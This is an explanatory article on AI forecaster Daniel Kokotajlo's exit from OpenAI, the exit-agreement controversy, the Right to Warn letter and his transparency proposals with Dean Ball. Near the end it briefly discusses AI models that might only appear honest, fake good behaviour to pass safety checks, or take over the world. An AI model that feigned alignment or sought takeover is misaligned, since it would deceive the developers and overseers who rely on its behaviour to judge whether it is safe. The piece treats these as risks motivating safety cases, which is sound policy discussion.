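# Daniel Kokotajlo's move from OpenAI governance work to transparency and whistleblower advocacy

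## His work at OpenAI, his resignation and the exit agreement he refused

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI is one of a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their time. Its declared aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Kokotajlo left because he no longer believed that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. When he left, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI, although refusing put most of his family's wealth at risk. He has since campaigned for more openness from AI companies and protection for employees who raise alarms, and he co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

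### A forecaster on the governance team

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo to forecast AI progress, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. He also did scenario planning, writing detailed accounts of how the next few years might go, to work out which decisions would be needed. He contributed to strategy papers on testing models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

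Before joining OpenAI, he had published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. When he later reviewed it, he judged that he had been right about chatbots and most wrong about AI propaganda and censorship, which the story covers at length. Grading one's own forecast is not the strictest test, but he had made early predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, which few people writing about AI in 2021 had done.

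In his previous job, at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had thought AGI might arrive around 2050. The speed of progress changed his mind. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. These were personal estimates, not calculated from a formula, and he has since revised his dates. They explain how he saw OpenAI. Because he thought AGI might be only three years away, he couldn't assume that a company putting off its safety work would catch up in time, as someone who expected AGI in twenty-five years might.

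### Why he lost confidence

In a public statement on 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that the company "never made this pivot". In 2023 he had told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" by spending more time and resources on guarding against the risks of AI and less on pushing ahead with better models. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

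His most concrete complaint was about the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and its partner Microsoft ran jointly to review new models for major risks before their public release. Kokotajlo told the Times that such safeguards rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was a new version of the Bing search engine that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the tests. He said that the board learned of them through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

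Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft soon walked back its denial, and Kevin Roose, who wrote the Times report, called it rare for a company to do so this publicly. Roose thought some people at Microsoft had not known, or had not wanted to say, that the company had bypassed the board and used OpenAI's model. The first part of Kokotajlo's story, which he had heard secondhand, therefore seems correct, but the part about the board's inaction still rests on his word.

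Kokotajlo's concern went beyond this example. In the email telling his team he was leaving, he wrote, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." He was concerned that the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He described OpenAI to the Times as recklessly racing to be first, and the industry as a few private companies racing each other in secret. Together, these remarks amount to an argument that a company in a race loses ground with every delay, so its staff have a constant motive to find each particular risk acceptable. They can do this without being dishonest, because people can sincerely want more caution, agree with a colleague who asks for it, and still find a reason not to delay the current launch.

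Plain disagreement could also explain the same facts, and would be less damning. A manager who thinks that AGI is further off, or that catastrophe is unlikely, would make many of the choices Kokotajlo objected to without rationalising anything. OpenAI's answer was closer to this explanation. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". An outsider cannot easily tell motivated reasoning from a different estimate of the danger, but can check whether the company kept the promises it made based on its own estimate. On that point, the evidence favours Kokotajlo. OpenAI had publicly promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The magazine Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received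 it.

Others were leaving for similar reasons. Jan Leike, who led that team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Lawfare noted that Cullen O'Keefe, another member of the governance team, had quit at about the same time as Kokotajlo. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). His estimate is not a company figure, and some of those staff may have left for other reasons.

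### How the exit agreement worked

The agreement that Kokotajlo refused had force because technology companies give employees much of their pay in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn gradually and own once it vests. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story of the agreement, discussed the details with the writer Patrick McKenzie in the podcast episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. McKenzie said that people in the industry regard vested equity as close to salary already in their bank account. At OpenAI, equity took the form of profit participation units, which are claims on the company's future profits. Many employees earned more in units than in salary.

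When they were hired, OpenAI employees signed paperwork saying that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within sixty days or the company would cancel their units, including vested ones. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of claims, in which the two sides agree not to sue each other over what has happened so far. Even a careful reader could have taken the requirement to mean only that, and none of the people Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given it much thought.

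The contract that departing employees actually received was much longer. Besides a release, it contained a non-disparagement clause that barred signers for life from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. A confidentiality provision covered the contract itself, so signers could not explain their silence or acknowledge that there was a reason for it. The contract also included a broad ban on "interference" with the company's business and a ban on soliciting its staff.

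The hiring papers set a deadline of sixty days, but documents that Vox later published showed that OpenAI gave some people seven. In one exchange, the company declined to extend the seven days and discouraged the person from consulting a lawyer. People who pushed back did get more time. Piper told McKenzie that the employees who handled this best turned down invitations to discuss it by phone and asked for answers by email, and their correspondence later became much of the evidence.

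Even former employees who kept their units needed OpenAI's cooperation to sell them. The company was privately held, and employees could sell only in tender offers, occasional events for which OpenAI lined up buyers and decided who could take part. Vox reported that when departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, the company instead warned them that they might be shut out of these sales. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million worth each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This alarmed former employees, because they had sent the US tax authority papers giving the fair market value of their units as zero. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

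To secure departing employees' silence, OpenAI threatened to take back pay for work they had already done and offered them nothing new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider quoted. Companies often offer severance pay in return for silence, but a well-paid engineer can turn that down. Piper, who dislikes the practice, told McKenzie that it would not have been remarkable at OpenAI either.

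Kokotajlo's units were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. He wrote in June that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak later was worth more to them. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted his decision, and the paperwork made it clear to him that he would lose the units when the sixty days were up.

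Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, has said that he also turned down close to a million dollars in equity offered on the same condition. The secrecy provision was part of the contract, so it bound only the people who signed. Kokotajlo could therefore say in public that the document existed, what it required and what OpenAI had threatened, while colleagues who had signed could not even confirm his account.

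### May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and at first neither gave reasons. On Friday 17 May Vox published Piper's first report, which offered an explanation of why former OpenAI employees so seldom talked about the company. Piper had seen the exit agreement and described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy about the ban, and the threat to vested equity. Kokotajlo spoke to Vox by name and said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

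Altman replied the next day on X. According to Business Insider, he confirmed that the clause was real but said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would drop the language from its exit papers. He wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have".

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report, based on a large set of leaked documents, that made the apology harder to accept. The signatures, which Gizmodo contrasted with Altman's statement, included those of Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, head of personnel Diane Yoon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company its power over vested equity, and Lightcap had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI said its executives noticed the problem in February 2024 and began changing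 the documents in April, but Vox found the old language in papers Lightcap had signed as late as 29 April.

Altman may have signed the incorporation papers without reading every clause, since chief executives sign many such papers. It is harder to believe that the whole senior team missed the power to cancel vested equity. That power was rare enough that somebody must have asked for it, and the company stated the threat plainly in its notices to departing employees. The matter came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a judge for permission to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. In a declaration to the court, one former employee, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them. This is Markov's word against Altman's. The dated signatures are better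 evidence, and they show at least that Altman had signed documents granting the power he said he had not known the company was using.

OpenAI backed down on Thursday 23 May. In a message to former employees, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations unless those obligations were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

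### What the release left in place

The wording of that message varied, and the difference matters legally. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit and its staff held no equity, received a notice that OpenAI "is releasing you" from any non-disparagement provision. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, reported being told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A release ends the obligation, whereas a statement of intent leaves the contract in force, and OpenAI could later change its mind, for instance under new management or after especially damaging criticism. Beth Barnes, a former employee who now runs the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that the contract she had signed could only be changed in writing signed by both parties, and that an email from the company did not obviously count.

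The gap was probably smaller in practice than on paper. OpenAI had told the press it was releasing people, so it would have had a hard time suing one of them for relying on that statement. Piper was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely, and the half-dozen or so former employees she had been in touch with beforehand all later told her they were free. Even the clearer wording left some uncertainty. Schlatter's notice lifted the ban on criticism but did not mention the ban on disclosing the agreement, so he felt unable to announce his release without permission. He wrote to the company to ask for it, and the company agreed.

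Kokotajlo had signed nothing on leaving, so he needed no release, but the reversal let him keep his equity. He had been ready to forfeit it, and people often say that he did so in order to speak. Some reports from mid-May also say this, because that was how things stood at the time. He left in April, so the sixty days after his departure could not have ended before the end of May, and by 23 May OpenAI had promised in writing not to cancel anyone's vested units. Keeping the equity takes little away from his decision, since he had every reason to expect to lose it when he made that choice. He still depended on the company's tender offers to turn the units into cash.

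He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreements he had signed when OpenAI hired him, which according to The Decoder prevented him from saying everything he knew. Nearly all technology workers sign such agreements, and people easily confuse them with non-disparagement clauses. A non-disparagement clause would forbid a former employee from calling OpenAI's published safety plan inadequate, but a confidentiality agreement would not, because the plan is public. A confidentiality agreement would forbid the same person from revealing the results of an internal safety test on an unreleased model, even if the results were flattering.

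Barnes thought confidentiality agreements did more than non-disparagement clauses to hold back criticism of AI companies on safety. Most of what an insider could usefully say draws on things seen inside the company, which a confidentiality agreement already covers, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a ban on criticism based on public facts. She had signed OpenAI's exit agreement and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting what she did. She had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was still permitted. In her experience informal pressures mattered more, such as the worry that a company would become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for friends who still worked there. Her experience is a reason to doubt that the exit agreement explains all of the silence around OpenAI before May 2024. On her view, abolishing the agreement, which Kokotajlo's refusal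 had helped to bring about, also left the larger restriction, confidentiality, in place. He and other current and former employees addressed confidentiality in an open letter on 4 June.

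## The "Right to Warn" letter and the dispute over confidential information

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short letter dated 4 June 2024, is mostly about who knows of AI's dangers and whom those people may tell. The signatories wrote that they believed in AI's benefits and feared harms ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction.

### The argument and its signatories

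AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily find out, such as what an unreleased model can do and how well its safeguards work. The signatories argued that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, no obligation to share it with civil society, and strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Until governments supervised the companies properly, current and former employees would be "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But broad confidentiality agreements let those employees raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

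In *OpenAI #8*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a statement by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter. Hilton pointed out that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that the public has no good way to check whether they keep them. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, was thorough and well drafted. But he worried that the teams applying it might get too little time, and that an employee who noticed could tell only the company. Until recently, OpenAI had also threatened in its sign-on agreements to take vested equity from staff it fired for breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited OpenAI with withdrawing that threat, but noted that it could still fire people and sue them for damages.

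Thirteen people signed the letter. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind and formerly of Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they feared retaliation. Nanda, the only named signatory still working at a frontier AI company, wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every company. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

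Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, Lessig approached Kokotajlo after Vox reported on the exit agreement. He had earlier advised Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who accused the company of putting profits before safety. Lessig also argued publicly for a right to warn, which he compared to having fire alarms in schools. "Employees are an important line of safety defence," he told the Times in the report the NZ Herald carried. He was soon representing 15 former OpenAI employees and told Gazetteer SF that he was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit against OpenAI.

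### What the four principles would allow

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism of it for risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will help to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff, past or present, can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
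3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism". Staff, past or present, may take risk-related concerns about its technologies to the public as well as to the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise, provided that they give proper protection to trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff, past or present, who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed".

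In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that people reporting a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. Until then, people "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained the terms. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, even if no one has broken a law. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company. Trade secrets and intellectual property are the part that would help a competitor copy its systems.

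An invented example shows how the principles differ. Ana works at an AI company, where she tests whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. She planned four weeks of tests, but her managers cut them to one so that the model can launch on time. The early results worry her. No law sets a minimum testing period, so nobody has done anything illegal, and her confidentiality agreement forbids her to discuss any of this outside the company.

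Under the first principle, Ana could publicly call the company's published testing plan inadequate without risking her vested equity. She couldn't mention the shortened tests, because they are not public. The second principle would let her send the schedule and the early results anonymously to the board, any relevant regulator and an outside body of experts. Saunders wanted all of them to receive a report at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest could assess it. The outside body would have to protect the company's secrets but could say publicly that it had received worrying reports.

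The third principle would let Ana tell the public that her managers had cut the tests from four weeks to one, since this would not help a competitor build anything. She would need the fourth only if she could not explain the danger without revealing how the model or the tests worked. In one of Saunders's examples, a company has 30 days to respond to an anonymous report. An employee who hears nothing then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. That would be too slow for Ana, whose company would have launched the model weeks earlier. A process meant to prevent harm from a launch would need a much shorter deadline for urgent cases.

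The letter's principles leave open whether employees must report concerns internally before speaking publicly. The third lets them go to the public first, as long as they protect trade secrets. But in the fourth, the signatories accepted that concerns should start in the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Saunders acknowledged that companies would have to work out these details, and described the four points as principles, not laws.

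### Whether employees could be trusted with the decision

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but thought the letter was a serious mistake. In comments reprinted by Mowshowitz, he argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. He thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that the signatories should have asked only for freedom to discuss risk without using confidential material.

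Achiam also feared that safety staff would lose the trust they depended on. He said AI companies had long let employees talk publicly about catastrophic risk, and their leaders had even supported it, as long as nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers announced that they might break that rule whenever they felt morally obliged to, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The researchers would then learn less about upcoming launches and have less chance of stopping a dangerous one.

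"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, since they limited disclosures to risk-related information and told people to reveal no more than necessary. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. They also believed no adequate process existed yet, so staff at a company that adopted the fourth principle then could have taken their concerns directly to the public. Achiam's narrower alternative avoids this problem, but it would not help Ana, because the shortened tests are confidential.

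Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed his prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay or stop one, because they didn't want to launch something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that someone with the power to obstruct a launch can still be welcome in meetings. It is weaker evidence that colleagues would be as open with someone who might later take what they heard to a reporter, which was the part of the letter Achiam objected to most. Askell also mentioned that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework.

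Saunders and Ziegler said the aim was to get companies to build a reporting process that people would use. Saunders wrote that if the process was fair and responsive, employees should never need to go public. On this view, the fourth principle is mainly an incentive, since a company can keep its secrets by setting up a process its employees trust. Without such pressure, a company could set up a hotline and ignore the reports.

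Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but not the remedy. He called the first three principles "entirely uncontroversial", although he doubted companies would follow the third in practice. He thought the fourth went too far as written, though not as far as Achiam claimed. He did not believe any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm, but he did not go as far as saying they should guarantee not to fire them. Ideally, he thought, a regulator would receive such information in confidence. Failing that, an employee who saw a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, treating the warning as a duty more than a right.

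Few people will make the sacrifice his fallback requires. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and very few are known to have refused. Someone who breaches confidentiality risks a lawsuit as well as lost pay, so even fewer would probably do it. But these risks also discourage people from leaking over weak evidence or a grudge. A regulator that took confidential reports would avoid much of this trade-off, because an employee could report a danger without publishing secrets or relying on the company. Kokotajlo told the Times that the industry needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure".

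### Thin allegations and OpenAI's reply

Some readers expected more from a group of insiders. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times report concerned Microsoft's tests of Bing, and Microsoft then denied it. The newsletter acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. That is possible, but people with nothing serious to reveal could offer the same explanation, so the letter is poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger. The letter's case for better reporting channels doesn't depend on such a danger existing. Platformer also criticized the signatories for saying little about what safe development would look like. That is harder to excuse, because they could have described it without revealing any secrets.

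OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous "integrity hotline". OpenAI had introduced the hotline shortly before the letter, in March according to what it told senators in July 2024, or in April according to a page by OpenAI (2026). The hotline met part of the letter's second principle, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts, and for anonymity that employees could verify. Google declined to comment.

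Anthropic changed its own contracts at about the same time. According to AIWI, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed. The letter appeared three days after the removals began, so the earlier outcry over OpenAI's exit agreement is a more likely cause than the letter.

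### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets. They argued that OpenAI's contracts already broke the law by discouraging reports to the government, whereas the open letter had called for new protection for people who report risks that break no law.

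Their lawyers described four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that employees could not disclose agreements that themselves contained violations, and that they had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The complainants asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees of their right to report violations.

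The law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, did not reveal who its clients were or how many there were, so there are no public grounds for attributing the complaint to Kokotajlo. According to AIWI, no one has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

On 22 July, five US senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to remove any contract terms it could use to punish people who raised concerns publicly, such as by barring former employees from tender offers (Schatz et al., 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, repeating the company's assurance about vested equity. He did not answer the question about tender offers, although exclusion from a sale could also hinder a "vested economic benefit", in the words of the first principle.

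Kwon also said that OpenAI was keeping its 20 per cent computing promise, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company over several years, not just the superalignment team. Outsiders could read the original promise but could not see how OpenAI was allocating its computing power, which was the problem Hilton had described.

The Washington Post had reported a real case resembling Ana's. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a later Post story carried by the Press Herald, reports that an OpenAI representative had spoken of squeezing safety testing of GPT-4o into a week before its launch in May. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to Sam Altman that employees seemed to have aired their safety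 concerns publicly only after a product was out. They asked how many hotline reports had reached the board, and which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook permitted a disclosure that an employment contract forbade.

A week earlier, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley had written to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed its contracts and how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). Altman answered on X that the company wanted people to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", and a spokesperson said its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency.

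### OpenAI's published policy

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The company said it had long had such a policy, so it is unclear how much of the text was a response to the letter. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. The policy also allowed reports to agencies that enforce laws or regulations, and prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously.

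The policy gave employees no right to take risk-related concerns to the public or to independent experts. OpenAI promised to investigate reports that someone had broken a law or a company policy, including its AI safety policies, and to send some of them to the board's audit committee. But it would refer concerns about product launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them.

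If Ana worked at OpenAI under this policy and a written internal rule required four weeks of testing, she could report a violation and expect an investigation. But if her managers were free to decide how long testing should last, her concern could go back to the people who had shortened it. OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026 to apply equally to concerns about the safety of its technology, but the policy still barred employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

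## The TIME op-ed with Dean Ball

Four months after the open letter, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published a more detailed set of demands in a Time op-ed, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (15 October 2024). Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, was a prominent critic of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Kokotajlo had publicly supported. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill about two weeks before the op-ed appeared.

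### Opposite sides of SB 1047

SB 1047 mainly covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a mass killing with a biological weapon. From 2026, they would also have had to hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

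On 22 August 2024, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Saunders and Kokotajlo urged Newsom and the leaders of the legislature to pass the bill. They argued that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily committed to most of its requirements, and that it would mainly force them to show the public they were keeping those commitments. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal action, but Saunders and Kokotajlo did not expect Congress to act. They also dismissed the fear that AI companies would leave California, since the bill would apply to anyone doing business there.

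Ball (2024) had attacked SB 1047 since April, when he complained in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* that it turned "the stuff of science fiction" into law. Developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability", and he thought this would be very hard for a general-purpose tool. After legislators softened the bill, Ball still objected in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that unelected officials would set vague guidelines and that developers would be liable for major crimes other people committed with their models.

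Ball worried most about how SB 1047 would affect open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In a podcast with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, he said that a developer can't monitor what people do with their copies, and that he could not see how anyone could release much more capable open models under the bill. But he also named parts of it worth saving: published safety plans, whistleblower protections and possibly audits. The dispute over the bill had largely been about how capable AI would become, and people inside the companies knew far more about that than he did. He wanted to narrow this gap in knowledge before anyone wrote rules for AI development.

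### Why they chose transparency

In their TIME op-ed, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected AGI. Much of the evidence that could settle the question was inside a few companies that now rarely published their most advanced research. These companies said they wanted democratic deliberation about AI policy, but Ball and Kokotajlo argued that deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building. They warned that a badly informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. A company might even build a world-changing system more or less in secret, known only to its staff and perhaps a few senior officials.

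Kokotajlo and Ball called transparency "lower-downside" than other possible regulation. They did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If AI turns out to be fairly harmless, a law requiring government approval for new models would have delayed useful products needlessly, while a disclosure law would mostly have produced unnecessary paperwork. If AI turns out to be dangerous, the disclosures will help lawmakers write better rules. Disclosure still has a drawback, because rivals who learn that one company has reached a capability will know that they can reach it too.

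Kokotajlo and Ball discussed their reasons at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode recorded shortly before the November 2024 election. The host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Both guests feared that AI would concentrate power. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company spends billions of dollars training a model and can then copy it cheaply, so whoever controls the computers controls every copy. If researchers also learned to make AGIs reliably obedient, he said, a leader with an army of them would have firmer control than any dictator has had over human soldiers.

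This fear had warmed Kokotajlo to open-source AGI, which he used to be "quite against." He reasoned that if companies had to release their models as they trained them, many people could run them and no single owner would dominate. Ball had defended open models for a similar reason, and thought the extra risks they might create were worth taking. The four measures in their op-ed would let outsiders see what a company was building without requiring it to open-source the model.

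### The four measures

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that governments could impose each measure by law or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

Kokotajlo and Ball first asked companies to tell the public as soon as they observed a major new capability in a model, which could be well before its release. Companies could keep secret how they had achieved it. Each company's own safety framework would define which capabilities counted. Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorts models into numbered safety levels and would announce that one had moved from level 2 to level 3. The federal AI Safety Institute could also make the announcement without naming the company. However, a company with vague thresholds would seldom have to disclose anything, and Ball noted that some companies had not published a framework.

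Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted every frontier AI company to publish the documents that describe how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI already had a public model spec, which put its own instructions ahead of those of developers using its models, and developers' instructions ahead of users'. Anthropic had published the "constitution" it used in training. The op-ed set no deadline and, for this measure, mentioned no exceptions for sensitive material. A published spec lets users tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or what the company intended, and lets outsiders spot problems in the spec itself. Kokotajlo and Ball's main argument was democratic, that people deserve to know which goals and principles companies train AI to follow as it spreads through the economy and government.

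On the podcast, Kokotajlo illustrated this with Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. He said it had hidden instructions to add diversity even when users did not want it. The result was silly, but he found the idea of an AGI with hidden instructions terrifying, because nearly everyone might rely on systems with an agenda known only to the few people who had chosen it.

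The third proposal was that companies publish safety cases. A safety framework sets out a company's general approach, while a safety case, as Ball described it, explains why one model is consistent with that approach. Companies would have to explain why a model would pursue its intended goals, or at least why it would not cause a catastrophe. Safety cases would cover models still in internal use, and companies could remove sensitive intellectual property from the published versions. Kokotajlo and Ball set no deadline for publishing them. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases, but scientists and the public could check them for mistakes.

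Kokotajlo said that the document for GPT-4 could have been a single paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to take over the world. For a system clever enough to fake good behaviour, it would need many pages to describe the company's experiments and explain why they showed that the system was not pretending.

Kokotajlo wanted the conversations he used to have in OpenAI's cafeteria to happen in public. He would tell colleagues that their training methods might produce a model that only appeared honest and helpful. Some had ideas for preventing this, some thought it could wait, and others dismissed the concern. He thought academics should be able to examine those answers, because otherwise a few people on one team might settle the matter among themselves.

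The remaining measure, whistleblower protection, was meant to ensure that companies complied with the other three. SB 1047 had provided for annual audits, but the op-ed did not. Ball explained on the podcast that without government audits or investigations, whistleblowers would be the means of enforcement. If a company ignored its published safety plan, an employee could take evidence to the government, which could then act. He considered whistleblower protection essential whether or not the other three measures were adopted. He and Kokotajlo proposed starting from the final text of SB 1047, whose whistleblower protections they judged "reasonably close to the ideal".

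### What the SB 1047 clause protected

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill prepared for a hearing on 18 June, opened by quoting the Right to Warn letter. The final clause, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to give information to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner, or retaliating against those who did. Employment contracts could not have taken this right away.

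An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An employee could report the risk even if the company had broken no law, which was the gap the letter's signatories had complained about. Critical harm included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
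- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. They had to share the reports at least every quarter with officers and directors not implicated in them. The clause covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks.

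Ana, the invented tester whose managers cut her tests from four weeks to one, might have been able to use either ground. If her company's safety plan required four weeks, her managers had broken the bill's rule that developers follow their plans as written. Otherwise, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model created an unreasonable risk of a cyberattack causing critical harm. She could have given confidential test results to the attorney general, but the clause would not have protected her if she had gone to a reporter or an independent expert.

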